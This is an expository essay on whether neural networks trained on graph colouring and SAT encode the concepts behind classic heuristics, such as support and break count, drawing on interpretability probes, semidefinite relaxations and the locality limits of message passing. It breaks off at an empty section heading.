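# Do neural networks trained on combinatorial problems learn the concepts behind hand-crafted heuristics?

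## The problems, the heuristics and what would count as a match

A combinatorial problem is the task of finding a good arrangement among a finite but enormous number of possibilities, such as colours for the vertices of a graph, truth values for the variables of a formula, or an order in which to visit cities. For many of these problems, no known method is both fast and always right, so programmers have long relied on heuristics, hand-designed rules that find good solutions quickly without guaranteeing the best one. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks, called learned solvers, to do the same job. Designers often give these networks no rules, only problem instances and some measure of success, which leaves open what the networks compute to reach an answer.

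In *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning*, Lemos, Prates and colleagues (2019) trained a network on pairs of random graphs that differed by a single edge. Each graph was labelled only with whether a given number of colours is enough to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. *From Black Box to Algorithmic Insight* (Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik, 2025) later examined the trained network on the three-colour problem and reported that its internal values track something close to a count of each vertex's neighbours in the other colour classes. Alon and Kahale (1994) had already built a colouring algorithm that depends on such counts, in *A spectral technique for coloring random 3-colorable graphs*. Did the network rediscover their idea, or does it compute something that is only correlated with it?

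### Four problems and a heuristic for each

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by an edge. Graph colouring is the task of giving every vertex a colour without creating a conflict, an edge whose two ends have the same colour. The aim is to use as few colours as possible, or to decide whether k colours are enough. Deciding this is NP-complete even for k = 3, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Brélaz, in *New methods to color the vertices of a graph* (1979), proposed colouring the vertices one at a time in an order set by saturation degree, the number of different colours among a vertex's neighbours. At each step the algorithm takes the uncoloured vertex with the highest saturation degree, so that the most constrained vertex is coloured before it runs out of options. It gives that vertex a colour that none of its neighbours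 has, adding a new colour only when it must.

*Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions* (Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan, 2008) describes a closely related heuristic for a fixed number of colours, k. It picks a random vertex among those with the fewest colours left and gives it a random one of those colours. On random graphs this works up to an average of about k ln k neighbours per vertex. Colourings exist up to roughly twice that density, but in 2008 no known fast algorithm did essentially better for large k.

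Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, starts from a list of clauses. A clause joins a few literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution assigns true or false to every variable so that each clause has at least one true literal. WalkSAT, a heuristic that *Parallel Tempering-Inspired Distributed Binary Optimization with In-Memory Computing* (2024) traces to Selman, Kautz and Cohen, starts from a random assignment and repairs it by flipping one variable at a time. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) sets out the standard rule for choosing the variable. The algorithm first picks a random false clause. Flipping any variable in that clause makes it true but may make other clauses false. A variable's break count is the number of true clauses that would become false if it were flipped. If some variable in the chosen clause has a break count of zero, the algorithm flips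 it. Otherwise, with a fixed probability, it flips a random variable in the clause, and the rest of the time it flips the one with the smallest break count. Without the random flips, the search could easily get stuck because it would always take the flip that looked best.

The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. The simplest heuristic is smallest-degree-first greedy, one of the baselines that *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) compared with learned solvers. The algorithm adds a vertex with the smallest degree, meaning the fewest neighbours, because this rules out the fewest other vertices. It then deletes that vertex and its neighbours from the graph, recounts the degrees of the remaining vertices, and repeats.

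The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. The nearest-neighbour heuristic is to go from the current city to the closest unvisited one. It is quick, but its tours tend to end with long trips back to cities that were skipped early on.

Each of these rules compares candidates by one number (saturation, break count, remaining degree or distance). A concept here means a quantity or rule of this kind that a person can define and can compute from the instance, either alone or together with the current partial solution.

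### Support

Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik looked in the colouring network for a concept called support. A vertex's support under a 3-colouring is the smaller of its neighbour counts in the two colours other than its own. For example, a red vertex with four blue and four green neighbours has support 4, because any change of colour creates four new conflicts. With seven blue and one green, its support is 1, because turning green creates only one new conflict. With eight blue and no green, its support is 0, because it can turn green without creating any. The vertex has degree 8 in all three cases, so support carries information that degree does not.

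Alon and Kahale's algorithm tests the support of each vertex, though they never use the word. They worked with planted instances, which are random graphs built around a hidden solution. In their graphs, each vertex has on average d neighbours in each of the two colour classes other than its own. The algorithm first gets a rough colouring from two eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix. Then, for about log n rounds, where n is the number of vertices in a class, it recolours every vertex with the colour least common among its neighbours. After that, it repeatedly uncolours any vertex with support below d/2, meaning fewer than d/2 neighbours in one of the other two classes. Finally, it colours the small pieces left uncoloured by exhaustive search.

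A well-supported colour should be right, because a well-supported error requires several wrong neighbours. Suppose a vertex is red but should be blue. None of its neighbours is blue in the correct colouring, so every neighbour that is blue now is also wrong, and a support of 4 means there are at least four of them. Alon and Kahale turn this into a proof. Any wrongly coloured vertex that survived the uncolouring would have at least d/2 wrongly coloured neighbours. Since the earlier rounds have already made the errors few, the surviving errors would form a small, tightly connected cluster. Sparse random graphs almost never contain a small cluster that dense, so no errors survive. The argument fails when the colouring is far from correct, because there are then enough errors to support one another.

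For SAT, Krivelevich, Sudakov and Vilenchik (2008), in *On the random satisfiable process*, give the definition: a variable supports a clause, under a given assignment, if its literal is the only true one in that clause. The variable's support is the number of clauses it supports. Set x, y and z all to true and take three clauses:

- (x or not-y or not-z): only the first literal is true, so x supports this clause.
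- (x or y or not-z): two literals are true, so no variable supports it.
- (not-x or y or not-z): only the middle literal is true, so y supports it.

Here x and y have support 1 and z has support 0. Flipping z makes no clause false, while flipping x makes the first clause false. Support therefore equals WalkSAT's break count, and WalkSAT's greedy step flips the least-supported variable in the chosen clause.

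Krivelevich and colleagues use support much as Alon and Kahale do. Their algorithm starts by giving each variable the value that more of its clauses favour, flips variables with low support for log n rounds, and then unassigns those whose support is still too low. The justification is also similar. If a variable supports t clauses in one solution and has the opposite value in another, each of those clauses must contain another variable that changed. Across a set of well-supported variables, the changed ones would have to share far more clauses than a small set of variables in a random formula does. So, in formulas with many clauses per variable, nearly all variables take the same value in every solution.

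Support is a stronger guarantee in colouring than in SAT. If a vertex with support s changes colour, at least s of its neighbours must change too. In SAT, flipping a variable with support s may require fewer than s further changes, because another variable may appear in several of the s clauses and satisfy them all with one flip. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan call a variable rigid if every solution that gives it another value differs from the current one in many places. They proved that in typical solutions of dense random instances nearly every variable is rigid. Checking rigidity directly would require knowing all the solutions, so support, which depends only on a variable's neighbours, serves as a quick local substitute.

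### How a learned solver works

Most of the solvers in question are graph neural networks. The network represents each vertex (or variable, clause or city) by a list of numbers, its embedding, and improves the embeddings by message passing: in every round, each vertex's embedding is recomputed from its old value and the combined embeddings of its neighbours. In the colouring network, as Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik describe it, an embedding has 64 numbers and the update has the form

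*new h(v) = U( h(v), sum of h(u) over all neighbours u of v, g )*

where h(v) is the embedding of vertex v, g is a summary of the whole graph and U is a function whose details come from training. The same U serves every vertex in every round, which is why one network can take graphs of any size. At the end, a small network turns each embedding into a single number, and the average of those numbers gives the yes-or-no answer.

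NeuroSAT, a well-known SAT solver, has the same general design. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a study of what NeuroSAT learned, describes a graph in which an edge connects each literal to the clauses it appears in. Each literal and each clause has an embedding of 128 numbers. Clauses update their embeddings from those of their literals, then literals update theirs from those of their clauses and their own negations.

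Neither network outputs a solution directly, so researchers recover one by clustering the embeddings into three groups for the colours or two for true and false.

Other solvers build a solution step by step. *Generating a Graph Colouring Heuristic with Deep Q-Learning and Graph Neural Networks* (2023) presents ReLCol, in which a network chooses the next vertex to colour and a fixed rule gives that vertex the first colour its neighbours allow. In a five-vertex example, vertex 0 and then vertex 4 get the first colour, vertex 3 needs a second, vertex 2 needs a third, and vertex 1 can reuse the second. The network chooses the order of the vertices, just as saturation degree does in Brélaz's algorithm, so the two can be compared unusually directly. For independent sets, Wu and colleagues distinguish solvers such as LTFT, which adds one vertex at a time and never removes one, from one-shot solvers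 such as DIFUSCO, which return the whole set at once.

The networks also differ in their training signal. The colouring network and NeuroSAT learned from one yes-or-no bit per instance. DIFUSCO learned from solved examples. ReLCol and LTFT learned by trial, from a reward based on the quality of their own solutions. The training signal affects how much a match with a heuristic would mean. Solved examples may reflect the methods of the program that solved them, and some designers feed hand-made features to the network or add a penalty for violated constraints to its training. A single bit provides very little guidance of this kind, which is why Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik chose the network they did.

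### Concepts that depend on an unfinished solution

Much of the research on concepts inside neural networks comes from image recognition, where a typical concept is a bird's beak. Whether a picture contains a beak doesn't depend on anything the network does. Support is different, because a vertex has no support until some colouring exists, and its support changes whenever a neighbour changes colour.

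Shoham, Cohen and colleagues distinguish SAT quantities that depend only on the formula, such as the number of variables that appear only once, from those that also depend on the current assignment. The second group includes the number of unsatisfied clauses and the number of clauses that flipping a given variable would make unsatisfied. A message-passing solver stores its current assignment in its embeddings and revises it from round to round. Chess, the setting for some of the best-known work on concepts, lacks this complication because the board and whose turn it is give a player nearly all the necessary information.

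In a step-by-step solver, the partial solution is part of the network's input at every step. In the colouring network and NeuroSAT, the researcher has to decode it from the embeddings, compute each vertex's or variable's support under the decoded solution, and then test whether the embeddings reflect that support. The support values therefore depend on the same embeddings they are compared with. A vertex whose embedding lies deep inside one cluster might look confidently coloured and well supported partly because of where the clustering placed the boundaries. The comparison still has some value, because support also depends on the graph's edges, which the clustering doesn't use. But the correlation needs more care than one between a network's activations and a photograph's label, which doesn't come from the network.

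### Encoded, used, same procedure

Claims that a network "learned" a heuristic's concept come in three strengths, and it is easy to make a stronger claim than the evidence supports. For example, Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik invite readers to treat their list of concepts as a description of the network as a "white-box textbook algorithm", but their evidence is correlations and plots.

A concept is encoded if a researcher can read it from the network's embeddings. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the concept from the embeddings. Outside combinatorial problems, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a program trained by playing itself, without human games. The concept of support is encoded in the colouring network in the same sense.

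Encoding is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because quantities can be correlated. Vertices with many neighbours usually have many in each colour class, so a network that tracked only degree would still seem to track support. A concept may also be readable in a part of the network that does not determine the output. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found human chess concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

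A network uses a concept if changing the concept changes the output as predicted. For images, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues mention a simple test, which is to remove the concept from the pictures and see whether the classifier gets worse. Support can't be removed from a graph this way because it isn't in the graph, so the corresponding experiment would have to change the solver's internal state. One could alter a single vertex's embedding so that a probe reads its support as 0 instead of 4, leave its decoded colour and the rest of the network unchanged, and check whether the vertex changes colour more readily in the following rounds. If it does not, the network has the number available but does not use it.

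The strongest claim is that the network's whole computation follows the heuristic's steps. To show that an independent-set solver is smallest-degree greedy, one would have to find where it counts the remaining neighbours, where it picks the smallest count, and where it recounts after each deletion. Showing that it picks the same vertices is not enough, because different rules can agree on most graphs. Analysis this complete exists mainly for tiny networks. The standard example is a network trained to add two numbers modulo p, which is the wrap-around addition of a clock face. Researchers traced its calculation from input to output and found that it turns the numbers into rotations around a circle and combines the rotations. People can write this procedure down and check it against the network, although a programmer would be unlikely to add the numbers this way. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues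 grant that such work makes cause and effect clear, but object that the result is still hard to explain in human terms.

### What qualifies as a concept

With enough ingenuity, a researcher can find a formula that matches almost any pattern in an embedding, so it helps to restrict what counts as a concept. The SAT study takes its restriction from work on chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. It is knowledge if it helps to solve a task, and a unit if it contains nothing superfluous. They test a candidate concept by teaching it to another agent. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues restate this as a requirement that a concept be useful, teachable and minimal.

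Schut and colleagues give each condition a concrete form in their chess work. They define a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and find it by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chooses with lines it rejects. At every step, the chosen line must score at least as high along that direction as the rejected ones (or at least as low, for plans that avoid something). To enforce minimality, they take the passing direction whose entries have the smallest total size, which pushes most entries to zero. They then show a second program, the student, positions that illustrate the concept. They keep the concept only if the student improves on similar positions, which it would not do with a random direction. Finally, they taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, who got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

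Support easily meets the conditions, since it tells a solver which values to leave alone, can be taught in a sentence, and is a single number per vertex or variable. But meeting them is weaker evidence about the network here than in chess. Schut and colleagues extracted their directions from AlphaZero, so a student's improvement was evidence about something AlphaZero contained. People defined support decades before anyone trained these networks, and Alon and Kahale had already proved that it helps. Their proof would lead us to expect a second solver to improve after learning about support, whether or not the first network ever computed it.

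## Theory: which quantities a network's structure makes easy to compute

In the colouring network, each round begins by adding up the embeddings of a vertex's neighbours. This addition is built in, and training changes only the function U applied to the sum. Support compares how many neighbours have each colour, so computing it is also mostly addition. A trained network might therefore contain these counts because of its structure, regardless of what it learned.

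### Counts from a sum

Suppose each vertex's embedding is its colour in one-hot form, with red as (1, 0, 0), blue as (0, 1, 0) and green as (0, 0, 1). A vertex with one red, three blue and four green neighbours then receives the sum (1, 3, 4). In general, the sum lists the neighbour counts (n1, n2, n3). If the vertex is red, n1 is its number of conflicts and the smaller of n2 and n3 is its support, so U only has to compare n2 and n3.

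Other codes work too. If red, blue and green vertices have embeddings a1, a2 and a3, then a vertex with n1 red, n2 blue and n3 green neighbours receives the sum n1·a1 + n2·a2 + n3·a3. A linear probe can recover all three counts exactly from this sum, as long as none of the three embeddings is a weighted sum of the other two. Three random embeddings of 64 numbers each almost always meet that condition. So once a network's embeddings differ by colour, the counts reach U in the next round whatever the weights are. Degree is even easier to compute, because if every vertex starts with the same embedding, the first sum is that embedding multiplied by the degree.

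Some networks combine neighbours by taking the largest value in each position instead of the sum, which makes a different quantity easy to compute. With one-hot colours, the result has a 1 for every colour that occurs among the neighbours, and the number of 1s is the saturation degree that Brélaz's algorithm uses. Taking the maximum discards the counts, so support 1 and support 4 give the same result.

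### Repulsion from the neighbours

Now represent the colours by three unit vectors in the plane, e1, e2 and e3, at 120 degrees to one another. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for two vertices of the same colour and −1/2 for two of different colours. Push each vertex directly away from the sum of its neighbours:

*push = −(n1·e1 + n2·e2 + n3·e3)*

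To score colour i, take the inner product of the push with e_i. The n_i neighbours of colour i contribute −n_i, and the others contribute +1/2 each. For a vertex of degree d, this gives

*score(i) = −n_i + (d − n_i)/2 = d/2 − 1.5·n_i*

The best-scoring colour is the one that the fewest neighbours have. Moving each vertex to the corner closest in direction to its push therefore gives it that colour, which is the same as Alon and Kahale's recolouring step.

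For a vertex that is now red, the margin of red over the next-best colour is

*margin = 1.5 × (min(n2, n3) − n1) = 1.5 × (support − conflicts)*

Three red vertices of degree 8 and one of degree 2 show how this works:

| Red, blue and green neighbours | Support | Scores for red, blue, green | Margin of red | Margin if the push is rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4 | 4 | 4, −2, −2 | 6 | 1.5 |
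| 0, 1, 7 | 1 | 4, 2.5, −6.5 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 0, 0, 8 | 0 | 4, 4, −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Repulsion alone thus produces support, without a separate counting step. A vertex with well-balanced neighbours ends up at its own corner, and one with support 0 ends up midway between two corners. Shoham and colleagues observed a triangular arrangement of this kind in the trained colouring network.

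Rescaling weakens the match because it preserves only the balance between the colours. The degree-2 vertex with support 1 then has the same margin as the degree-8 vertex with support 4. Many networks rescale or squash their embeddings after each round. The colouring network updates them with an LSTM, a standard unit with a memory, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. A correlation with support could therefore be a correlation with balance instead, and comparing vertices of different degrees would help to separate the two.

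The triangle code also loses some information. Since e1 + e2 + e3 = 0, adding one neighbour of each colour leaves the sum unchanged. A vertex with counts (0, 4, 4) therefore has the same sum as one with counts (1, 5, 5), although their supports are 4 and 5. The sum still determines support minus conflicts, which equals support only when the vertex has no conflicts.

Real embeddings do not all lie exactly at the three corners. A neighbour halfway between the centre and a corner counts as half a neighbour, so vertices with a settled colour have more influence. A vertex may also keep part of its old position. If it starts at its corner and adds the push multiplied by a step size η, its margin becomes 1.5 × (1 + η(support − conflicts)). It then changes colour only if its conflicts exceed its support by more than 1/η.

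### Vector colourings

The triangle appeared earlier in the theory of algorithms, in *Approximate Graph Coloring by Semidefinite Programming*. Karger, Motwani and Sudan replaced the three colours with unit vectors that may point in any direction, in as many dimensions as the graph has vertices. In a vector 3-colouring, the vectors of adjacent vertices have an inner product of at most −1/2, so they are at least 120 degrees apart. The strict version requires exactly −1/2. Every 3-colourable graph has a strict vector 3-colouring, because one can put each colour class at a different corner of the triangle.

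The problem becomes tractable if the solution need not be a real colouring. The conditions are linear in the inner products between vectors, so optimising a linear function of those inner products is a semidefinite program, which known algorithms solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. However, the resulting vectors may spread over many dimensions without forming three clusters.

Turning the vectors back into colours is called rounding. Karger and colleagues' simpler method cuts the space with random planes through the origin. A random plane separates two vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π, so it separates the ends of each edge with probability at least 2/3. After r planes, the chance that an edge remains uncut is at most (1/3)^r. The planes divide the space into at most 2^r regions, and each region becomes a colour. If no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, about log₃ Δ planes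 are enough to colour half the vertices without conflicts, using roughly Δ^0.63 colours. Their better method picks a random direction and selects the vertices whose vectors point strongly along it. Few selected vertices are adjacent, since the vectors of neighbours point away from each other. This reduces the number of colours to about Δ^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

Better rounding can help only to a limited extent, because Karger and colleagues also exhibit graphs with n vertices that have a vector 3-colouring but need more than n^0.016 colours. A network could therefore solve the relaxed problem perfectly and still be far from a 3-colouring. Researchers read colours out of the colouring network by clustering, a cruder form of rounding that works when the embeddings already gather near three corners.

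### Networks that emulate the relaxation

Repulsion is itself a way of solving a semidefinite relaxation. Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, start from Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The relaxed problem gives each vertex a unit vector and makes the inner products across edges as small as possible in total. One step of gradient descent on this objective is

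*new v = old v − η × (sum of the neighbours' vectors), rescaled to length 1*

This is a round of message passing with no trained parts.

The goal of Max-Cut is to form two opposite groups, so its repulsion between adjacent vertices produces a triangle only on some graphs. Two adjacent vertices with no other neighbours end up 180 degrees apart. Three mutually adjacent vertices end up 120 degrees apart. The squared length of the sum of their unit vectors, v1 + v2 + v3, is 3 plus twice the sum of their inner products. It can't be negative, so the inner products must sum to at least −3/2, and 120-degree angles reach that minimum. The triangle is also the best arrangement for three equal colour classes with every possible edge between them. On a two-colourable graph, repulsion produces two opposite clusters instead.

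Yau and colleagues then let training adjust the step. Each layer of their network, OptGNN, multiplies the old vector and the neighbours' sum by a trained matrix, and one setting of the matrices reproduces plain repulsion. They extend the construction to all problems that ask for as many satisfied constraints as possible, including Max-Cut and the version of SAT that maximises the number of true clauses. They prove that, for any instance of these problems, some choice of weights brings the output within a chosen error of the relaxation's optimum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better approximation ratio than this relaxation.

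The theorem needs embeddings as long as the description of the instance and a number of layers that grows as the fourth power of that length. It also establishes that suitable weights exist, without showing that ordinary training finds them. The networks that Yau and colleagues actually trained were much smaller, and they did not behave like a faithful solver of the relaxation. On random formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses, OptGNN left 4.46 clauses false on average. Direct gradient descent on the same kind of objective left 6.85, and a dedicated semidefinite solver left 12.38. Training had evidently added something to the algorithm on which they modelled the network. (WalkSAT, from a single start, left only 0.94.)

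Training objectives can supply neighbour counts too. In *Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring*, Le, Zhao and Weber (2026) trained networks on graphs with known colourings, using an objective that pulls vertices of the same colour together and pushes neighbours apart. In one variant, the best possible embeddings put each colour on its own line and make adjacent vertices perpendicular. They also found that when all vertices of a colour share one vector, whether small movements of those vectors can improve the objective depends on the graph only through how many neighbours each vertex has in each of the other colour classes. If those counts were found in such a network, the objective would therefore be the first explanation to consider, before concluding that the network had discovered them independently. The colouring network's yes-or-no training signal has no term that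 would supply these counts.

### Belief propagation

For SAT, belief propagation, an older message-passing method, produces something close to support. It estimates the fraction of a formula's solutions in which each variable is true. *NSNet* (2022) describes the method's two kinds of message. A variable's message to a clause gives the probability of each of the variable's values when that clause is left out. A clause's message to a variable gives the probability that the clause is satisfied for each value of the variable.

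Suppose the incoming messages to the clause (x or y or z) make y and z each false with probability 0.9. The clause is certain to be true if x is true, but is true with probability only 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 if x is false. The clause therefore multiplies the odds that x is true by 1/0.19, or about 5. The variable multiplies the factors from all its clauses, or equivalently adds their logarithms.

Support emerges when the messages are nearly certain. Let every message give a variable's current value probability 1 − ε, with three literals in each clause. A clause that x alone satisfies adds about log(1/2ε) in favour of x's current value. A clause with another true literal adds almost nothing, and a false clause containing x adds about log(1/2ε) against. The total is

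*log(1/2ε) × (support − false clauses containing x)*

This has the same form as the margin in colouring, with false clauses in place of conflicts. A SAT network that had learned only a rough version of belief propagation would already compute a quantity closely related to WalkSAT's break count.

*NSNet* describes a trained network that contains belief propagation as a special case. The network's updates reduce to those of belief propagation if each message is a single number and the trained functions only pass it on or normalise it. In practice, each message has 64 numbers, and the updates learned in training can differ from belief propagation's.

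Rounding can fail here too. The formula (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) has two solutions, and each variable is true in one of them, so even a perfect estimate gives 1/2 for both. Rounding both the same way makes a clause false. *NSNet* therefore uses local search to repair the rounded values.

### How far messages travel

After t rounds of message passing, a vertex's embedding can depend only on the part of the graph within t edges of it, unless the network has a global component. Message passing is therefore close to an older subject, the study of computer networks in which each machine exchanges messages only with its neighbours.

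Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, proved that matching classes of graph networks and distributed local algorithms solve the same problems. A distributed local algorithm runs at every vertex at once and stops after a fixed number of exchanges between neighbors, however large the graph is. The proof assumes a limit on the degree, a finite set of possible input features, and no unique vertex labels or randomness.

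Known results about local algorithms then apply to these networks. For the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, the best guarantee such a network can give is a set at most twice the optimal size. For the smallest dominating set, in which every vertex is either chosen or next to a chosen one, the best guarantee is a factor of Δ + 1, which choosing every vertex also achieves. If each vertex also receives one of two labels as input, assigned so that every vertex has at least one neighbour with the other label, the factor falls to (Δ + 1)/2. Someone who finds a useful concept in a network should therefore check whether a designer supplied part of it as a feature.

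Sato and colleagues also cite Linial's theorem that no local algorithm, meaning one with a fixed number of rounds, can 3-colour every cycle. The number of rounds must grow with the size of the cycle, but only as log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it down to 1 or below. This is at most 5 for any graph that fits in a computer, so depth is a minor obstacle here. Symmetry is a more serious one, because all vertices in a cycle have the same degree. If they also start with the same embedding and update it by summing their neighbours' embeddings, they stay identical after any number of rounds, and neighbours always get the same colour. A valid colouring therefore requires something that distinguishes the vertices, such as random starting values.

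Randomness does not remove every limit. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, studied independent sets in random graphs where every vertex has exactly d neighbours. The largest such sets contain about 2(log d)/d of the vertices, and a simple greedy algorithm finds sets about half that size. Gamarnik showed that a network whose depth does not grow with the graph can't find sets larger than about half the maximum size, however wide its embeddings are and whatever update functions it uses. This holds as the graph's size tends to infinity, in the limit of large d.

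The reason is that any two independent sets close to the optimum share either many vertices or few, never an intermediate number. If one gradually replaces the random numbers that a local algorithm uses, its output also changes gradually, so its overlap with the original output would have to pass through the intermediate range. A local algorithm therefore can't reliably find sets that close to the optimum. Gamarnik derives a similar barrier for a version of Max-Cut in which each constraint involves an even number of vertices, at least four. For ordinary Max-Cut on random graphs, researchers conjecture that no such gap exists, and known message-passing algorithms come very close to the optimum.

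*On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the depth limits to a colouring task while allowing random starting values. The task is to estimate the smallest number of conflicts per vertex in any 2-colouring of a graph. Some pairs of graphs look alike in every small neighbourhood, yet one has a perfect 2-colouring and the other is far from having one. To tell them apart, a network needs depth that grows at least with the logarithm of the size of the graphs' connected pieces. An ordinary program can easily decide whether two colours suffice, so the only obstacle here is how far information must travel through the graph. The theorem assumes a fixed bound on the embeddings and on how sharply the final readout can react, and it does not cover networks with global attention, position labels or an extra node connected to everything. Le and Weber also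 show that on sufficiently tree-like graphs, a network with fixed weights and random starting values can estimate such quantities at any graph size, though whether training finds those weights is an open question.

None of these limits applies directly to the colouring network that Shoham and colleagues studied. In its original tests, the network ran for 32 rounds on random graphs of 40 to 60 vertices, which is more rounds than messages normally need to cross a graph of that size. The graph summary g also connects every vertex to every other. Limits for very large graphs can also be misleading at practical sizes. For example, Wu and colleagues found that KaMIS, a classical solver, did better on random graphs of up to a million vertices than a conjectured barrier for large independent sets would suggest.

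The limits are more useful as a guide to what a shallow network can compute. In one or two rounds it can compute degree, neighbour counts and support, but not rigidity. Any competent method that uses only information about nearby vertices will probably rely on something like support, so support is a poor way to tell such methods apart.

### Algorithmic alignment

A network that can represent a calculation won't necessarily learn it. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that several common types of network can approximate the same functions, yet generalise very differently from the same training data. The paper attributes this to algorithmic alignment, which is how closely a network's structure resembles that of an algorithm for the task.

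The main example is the Bellman–Ford method for shortest paths. In every round, for each vertex, the method adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest total. A graph network has the loops over rounds and neighbours built in, so it has to learn only the one-line update. A network without that structure would also have to learn both loops from examples.

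The formal definition divides a network into n modules. The network aligns with an algorithm if replacing the modules with suitable simple functions gives the algorithm's answer. The measure of alignment is n times the number of examples needed to learn the hardest of these functions, so a small value means good alignment. Xu and colleagues prove that a network can learn the task from about that many examples. However, the proof assumes that the modules are trained one after another and that each is given the correct intermediate answers, whereas ordinary training supplies only the final answer. It also assumes that small errors in a module's input cause only small errors later.

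In their experiments, which did use ordinary training, graph networks with enough rounds generalised on a shortest-path task but failed on subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to zero. A network that Xu and colleagues designed around exhaustive search succeeded. They leave approximation algorithms to future work, so applying their theorem to heuristics for colouring or SAT is an extrapolation, though a natural one. *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021), a survey, describes work that deliberately aligns a network with a chosen algorithm by shaping its parts and control flow.

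Message-passing networks align better with the quantities that some heuristics use than with the full procedures. Recolouring every vertex with its neighbours' least common colour fits message passing almost perfectly, because it takes one sum and one comparison per round and every vertex does it at once. WalkSAT fits only partly, because its break count is local but it flips one variable at a time, whereas a message-passing network updates all variables together. Smallest-degree greedy also fits only partly, because counting a vertex's remaining neighbours is easy but finding the smallest count requires a comparison across all vertices. We should therefore expect to find break counts and degrees in trained networks much more often than the full procedures that use them.

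### The case for untrained baselines

If the architecture supplies a quantity, finding that quantity in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced it. Repeating the measurement on the same architecture with its random starting weights helps separate the two. Suppose a probe predicts support from a trained network's embeddings with 90% accuracy. If the same kind of probe reaches 88% on the untrained network, the architecture accounts for nearly all of the result, whereas if it reaches 40%, most of the accuracy comes from training.

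The comparison needs care because support depends on a colouring, and there is no reason to expect an untrained network to contain a good one. Clustering its embeddings may produce a colouring with many conflicts and a very different range of supports. A fairer test would start both networks from the same point, for example by setting their embeddings according to a known colouring, then run one round and fit the probes.

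Random weights give the counts no particular role, so an untrained network could just as easily draw neighbours together as push them apart. A colouring network that consistently separates neighbours has therefore learned something, even if the untrained network already computes the counts. Plain repulsion is a useful second baseline because it pushes neighbours apart without any trained weights. If the colouring network's embeddings track support no better than those from plain repulsion, then gradient descent on a relaxation explains the match as well as a rediscovery of Alon and Kahale's idea does.

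## A network trained on graph colouring: neighbour counts in the embedding

GNN-GCP, the colouring network from *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning*, was trained only on yes-or-no answers. If its embeddings follow support, the match must come from the architecture, from training on those answers, or from the way researchers measured it. Shoham and colleagues attribute the match to training, but their measurements are more consistent with the other two explanations than they acknowledge.

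### The network and its training

Lemos and colleagues trained GNN-GCP on graphs of 40 to 60 vertices that need between three and seven colours. To make a training pair, they added edges to a random graph until an exact solver could no longer colour it with the target number of colours, then kept the graphs from before and after the last edge was added. The two graphs differ by only one edge, so counting edges barely helps to tell them apart. The network reached 82% accuracy.

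Shoham and colleagues say the training set had 4,096 graphs and suggest that its small size explains why accuracy falls sharply on larger graphs, at other densities and with other numbers of rounds. But *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning* reports 65,536 training graphs (2 × 2^15) and 4,096 test graphs, so the poor generalisation may need another explanation.

The network has an embedding for each available colour as well as for each vertex. The colour embeddings start at random values, and every colour exchanges messages with every vertex. All vertices therefore receive the same sum of colour messages, which serves as the graph summary g in the update rule. This shared sum can't move one vertex towards red and another towards blue, so any separation into colour classes has to come from the messages between vertices.

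Lemos and colleagues guessed that the network searches for a colouring by moving vertices that could share a colour close together. To test this, they used k-means, an algorithm that forms groups around k centres, to split the embeddings of 1,024 test graphs that the network had classified as colourable into as many groups as there were colours. They then computed the share of vertex pairs in each group that were joined by an edge. The average was below 5% for three colours and about 30% for seven. They took this to mean that the groups become less meaningful as the number of colours grows.

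Most of that decline probably reflects denser graphs. Zdeborová and Krząkała (2007), in *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs*, calculated that a large random graph stops being colourable at about 4.7 neighbours per vertex for three colours and 24.5 for seven. In a graph of 50 vertices, edges would then join about 10% of all pairs for three colours and 50% for seven, and the same percentages of pairs within random groups. The clusters therefore contained very roughly half as many conflicts as random groups would in both cases, which supports the guess but falls well short of a colouring. Only 3 of the 1,024 graphs ended up with a legal colouring.

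### Triangles, confidence and support

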